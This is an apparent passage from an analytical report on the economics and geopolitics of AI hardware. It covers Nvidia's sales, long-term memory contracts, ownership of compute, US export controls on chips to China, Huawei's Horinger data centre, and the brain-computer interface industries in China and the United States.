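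Nvidia may be allocating its chips to avoid depending on a few buyers. Its sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195% in a year, to $47.5 billion. Its sales to hyperscalers were larger, at $60.1 billion, but its growth figures imply a rise of only about 71%. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators, so Nvidia has a reason to help cloud companies that do not. But faster growth in demand from smaller clouds would produce the same figures.

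### Reserving capacity early

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Its sales and margin forecasts for the next quarter imply production costs of about $37 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than ten quarters of production costs, or fewer if sales keep growing. A start-up with a better chip design would struggle to reserve even a small fraction of that supply.

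Memory buyers are also increasingly signing three-to-five-year contracts that include prepayments or minimum prices, according to The Star's *AI rewrites the rules of memory chip sales* (2026). Some are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the agreed amount even if it takes less.

| Memory maker | Long-term commitments |
|---|---|
| Samsung | Expects contracts to cover 60–70% of medium- to long-term capacity |
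| SK hynix | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity, with 14 cloud companies |
| Micron | At least about $100 billion of revenue from 14 contracts |

Tom's Hardware's *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion* reports that Micron expects $22 billion in deposits and other commitments from its customers. At that ratio, a customer has to put up about $220 million for every $1 billion of memory. TrendForce cites a report that Samsung was discussing more than $10 billion in prepayments from Microsoft. Digital Citizen's *DRAM Makers Secure $38 Billion in Advance Payments* puts the total for memory makers at about $38 billion, which is plausible given these two figures but less well documented.

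A contract can reserve a quantity without fixing its price. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts* describes agreements that let suppliers adjust the price after delivery. Early contracts have therefore protected buyers from shortages better than from price increases.

### Who owns the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI calculated these shares from its data on who acquired chips designed by five companies, with compute measured in H100-equivalents. The data do not cover every owner.

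The world's total compute tripled in 2025 alone, so other owners' compute more than doubled even as their share shrank. Hyperscalers also rent out many of their chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and other customers, and rent chips from smaller clouds, so the compute a company owns differs from the compute it uses.

It is unclear whether the hyperscalers' share kept rising in 2026. Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, which would tend to lower that share. But Nvidia's figures leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, whose production was also growing quickly.

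### Who pays more or goes without

Small cloud companies that bought accelerators early benefit from higher rental prices, while new ones have to compete for scarce hardware. These companies' smallest customers have the least choice. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis asked every specialist AI cloud they knew for a small cluster, and none had one available.

University researchers have the same difficulty, since a group that needs 64 accelerators for a month cannot sign a five-year contract. Their position relative to companies was already weakening before the latest shortage. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that, in the AI supercomputers they tracked, companies' share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest.

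Even Apple could not avoid higher memory prices. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung raised the price of iPhone memory by over 80% and SK hynix by about 100%, according to press reports cited by TrendForce. *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply* (McGreevy, 2026) describes a policy report that warned of higher prices for phones, computers and cars.

Higher memory prices are likely to affect buyers of cheap phones most. If memory costs $3 per GB and its price doubles, a $900 phone with 12 GB costs $36 more to make, or 4% of its price. A $150 phone with 6 GB costs $18 more, or 12%.

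Electricity customers can gain or lose when a data centre arrives. For example, a utility's customers might pay $2 billion a year for 20 TWh, or $100 per MWh, before a 500 MW site adds 4.4 TWh to annual demand.

| Extra cost of serving the site | Total cost | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million a year, with spare plants and lines | $2.2 billion | $90 |
| $700 million a year, with new plants and lines | $2.7 billion | $111 |

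The IEA also distinguishes power systems with spare supply from tight ones. Regulators can also protect households by charging data centres for the equipment they need. In the PJM region, where supply is tight, data centres account for nearly half of recent capacity charges, so other customers there are probably worse off.

### Why the gains may not last

High profits give other companies a reason to enter the market. Developers who could not get turbines from GE Vernova or Siemens bought fuel cells from Bloom Energy and engines from companies such as Bergen and Wärtsilä. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that getting around the turbine shortage was far easier than many had feared. They had already warned that turbine orders might be near their peak. In November 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* reported slower growth.

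Memory profits have collapsed before. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*.

| Third quarter | SK hynix's operating profit |
|---|---|
| 2023 | −1.8 trillion won |
| 2024 | 7 trillion won |
| 2025 | 11.4 trillion won |
| 2026 | 83.3 trillion won |

Long-term contracts should soften the next fall. Suppose a chip costs $4 to make and its market price falls to $3. A manufacturer that sells everything at the market price loses $1 per chip. If it sells 60% under contracts with a minimum price of $6, it receives

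0.6 × $6 + 0.4 × $3 = $4.80 per chip

and still makes a profit. Customers might try to renegotiate, but a large prepayment makes it costly for them to walk away.

TechInsights expects Samsung, SK hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, which they would be unlikely to do if there were a severe glut before 2029. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but its forecast is weaker evidence because customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts with the company. The forecast is also at odds with TrendForce's base case, in which prices fall in 2028.

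SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than its record quarterly profit. If manufacturers pay out much of their profit, they will build less capacity than they could afford, and a glut will take longer to develop.

### How countries compare

| Country or region | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, cloud companies and capital | Tight grid, most leading chips made abroad |
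| China | Fast power construction, mineral refining | Few advanced chips and little HBM |
| Taiwan | Logic chips and packaging | Imported fuel and gases, military risk |
| South Korea | Memory | Exposure to memory booms and gluts |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Small role in other parts of AI hardware |
| Gulf states | Cheap energy and state investment funds | Need for American chips, war risk |
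| European Union | Large market and public funding | Few AI chips of its own |

The United States has the strongest overall position, because its companies own most of the world's AI compute and collect much of the profit. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. But the country depends on Taiwan for logic chips and on South Korea for most of its HBM.

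Taiwan will keep most of TSMC's new capacity. The company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. Foreign plants make American customers less vulnerable to a war or blockade, but they cost more to run.

South Korea has gained the most from the shortage relative to its size. SK hynix's profit in one quarter equalled about an eighth of the country's average quarterly GDP in 2024, and Samsung also makes memory. A fall in memory prices would therefore hurt the whole economy.

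The Netherlands has little of the AI industry but can affect all of it, because the Dutch government decides where ASML may export its chipmaking machines. In practice, the government's choices are limited because the machines contain American parts and the US government has pressed it to restrict sales to China.

Gulf states can pay for data centres and fuel them, but they need American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Since then the war with Iran has made the region look riskier. The IEA notes that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones.

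The EU wants "gigafactories", large public-private computing sites with about 100,000 advanced accelerators each. If those were Nvidia B300s, each site would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, and ten sites would equal about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The sites would give European researchers and companies more compute under European control, but much of the money would go to Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

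### American export controls

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that unequal trade dependence gives the less dependent country political power. Akimitsu applies this idea to AI hardware and points out that competition authorities can do little about foreign or state-controlled suppliers. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead. China has restricted exports of minerals, while the United States has restricted exports of chips, memory and the tools that make them.

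For chips, the American rules use a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The original US export limit for AI chips was a total processing performance of 4,800. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for sales to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory bandwidth is also under a limit. Its default is to refuse licences for chips that exceed either limit.

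| Nvidia chip | Calculation | Performance | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 because of its memory speed |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Case by case |
| B300 | about 5,000 × 8 | about 40,000 | Presumption of refusal |

A company exporting H200 chips to China must show that American customers will not face shortages. It may sell China no more than half as many as it sells in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. The American government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States. Sales have been hard to complete, partly because the Chinese government has discouraged purchases. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China in its November outlook.

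Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted sales of separate HBM stacks to China, including South Korean ones made with American technology. HBM inside a licensed accelerator is exempt, so China would get 141 GB with every H200. The United States has restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China since 2022. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China and requires licences for the company's more advanced immersion machines.

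The memory controls seem to limit China most at present. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each GB. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11-fold, but the gap in compute per GB grows to nine-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's total advantage:

2026: 73 × 3 = about 220-fold

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100-fold

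Smuggling would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets domestically, its output in 2028 would still be only 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking logic circuits vertically, but the first accelerator built this way will not arrive until 2030.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues for keeping US controls on chip exports to China. It estimates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that many would equal about 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The export rule allows Nvidia to sell that many to China only if it sells twice as many H200s to American customers, who increasingly want newer chips.

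Opponents of the controls worry that they guarantee Huawei a large home market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. However, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the chips' software is unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. The controls may therefore speed up Huawei's software development, but this may not make up for its lack of chips this decade.

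Nvidia has lost little revenue to the export controls on China because chips are in short supply. Its revenue doubled in a year with few sales to China, since other customers wanted every chip it could make. In a glut, the same controls would reduce its sales, and it would have more reason to lobby against them.

### Can abundant power make up for weaker chips?

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, offers a test. It has plenty of electricity but uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity is only 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents with 170 MW of power for computing equipment, which is

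170 MW ÷ 81,000 = about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent

An Nvidia rack with 72 B300s provides about 182 H100-equivalents of compute. If the rack draws 130 kW, each H100-equivalent needs about 0.7 kW, so Horinger uses about three times as much power for the same compute.

The extra electricity costs little. At $0.06 per kWh, 1.4 kW running all year costs about $740. Horinger's capital cost of $6.4 billion is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, over 100 times that yearly electricity cost. A country with abundant power can tolerate inefficient chips if it has enough of them.

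China does not have enough AI chips. To match Colossus 2, Horinger would need almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as it has, and about 2.4 GW of power. China added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, so the power would be far easier to find than the chips.

The gap is likely to widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will then have less than 3% of that capacity.

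Horinger does not represent all of China because it contains only Huawei chips. Chinese companies also use imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, rent compute abroad, and can spread work over many sites. But all Chinese data centres that rely on domestic chips draw on the same small supply, so building more of them would not relieve the shortage.

Electricity supply could matter more after 2030. One contributor to a 2025 forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States then, because it might have its own EUV machines and American power shortages might have worsened. This is possible, but it depends on China building those machines, which is one of the hardest manufacturing problems in the industry.

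### Advantages in neurotechnology

BCI companies cannot yet profit from scarcity in this way, because few of them have anything to sell. For now, a company gains more by improving its device quickly, which is the main reason to own a factory. Suppose its own plant costs $10 million a year plus $2,000 per device, while an outside manufacturer charges $12,000 per device. Owning the plant becomes cheaper only above

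$10 million ÷ ($12,000 − $2,000) = 1,000 devices a year

At 50 devices a year, owning a plant costs $9.5 million more than buying from a supplier. Neuralink and Precision Neuroscience implant far too few devices for their plants to save money on this basis, but they can test a new electrode without waiting for a supplier with bigger customers.

There is little evidence yet that owning factories makes implants more reliable. Neuralink made the threads that pulled out of its first patient's brain. Synchron bought a stake in a supplier of its stent material, but the implant's lead caused its trial to pause. Blackrock Neurotech has instead benefited from manufacturing by selling its electrode arrays to university trials that for years had few alternatives.

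China's government is trying to build a brain-computer interface industry. In August 2025, seven government bodies published a plan for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The state also controls device approval and much of the payment for treatment, so it can prepare hospitals and insurers before a device is ready. This helped Neuracle reach the market first, with a simple implant.

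American companies depend more on private investors, who have funded more ambitious devices, including implants with many more channels. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025, and Synchron raised $200 million. This investment does not guarantee that insurers will cover the implants. American companies also build on public research, whose funding has become less secure. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main federal neurotechnology programme, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025.

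Neuralink and Neuracle have implanted their devices in similar numbers of trial participants, so neither approach has a clear lead in patients. American companies' devices have more channels, but China is ahead on approval and payment.

American chip controls give the United States little power over Chinese brain-computer interfaces, because most implants can use chips made with older processes that Chinese factories already run. Regulators have more influence because they decide where companies can sell. Neuracle's Chinese approval does not let it sell in the United States, and Neuralink would still need approval in China if the FDA approved its implant, so each country's companies are likely to grow first at home.
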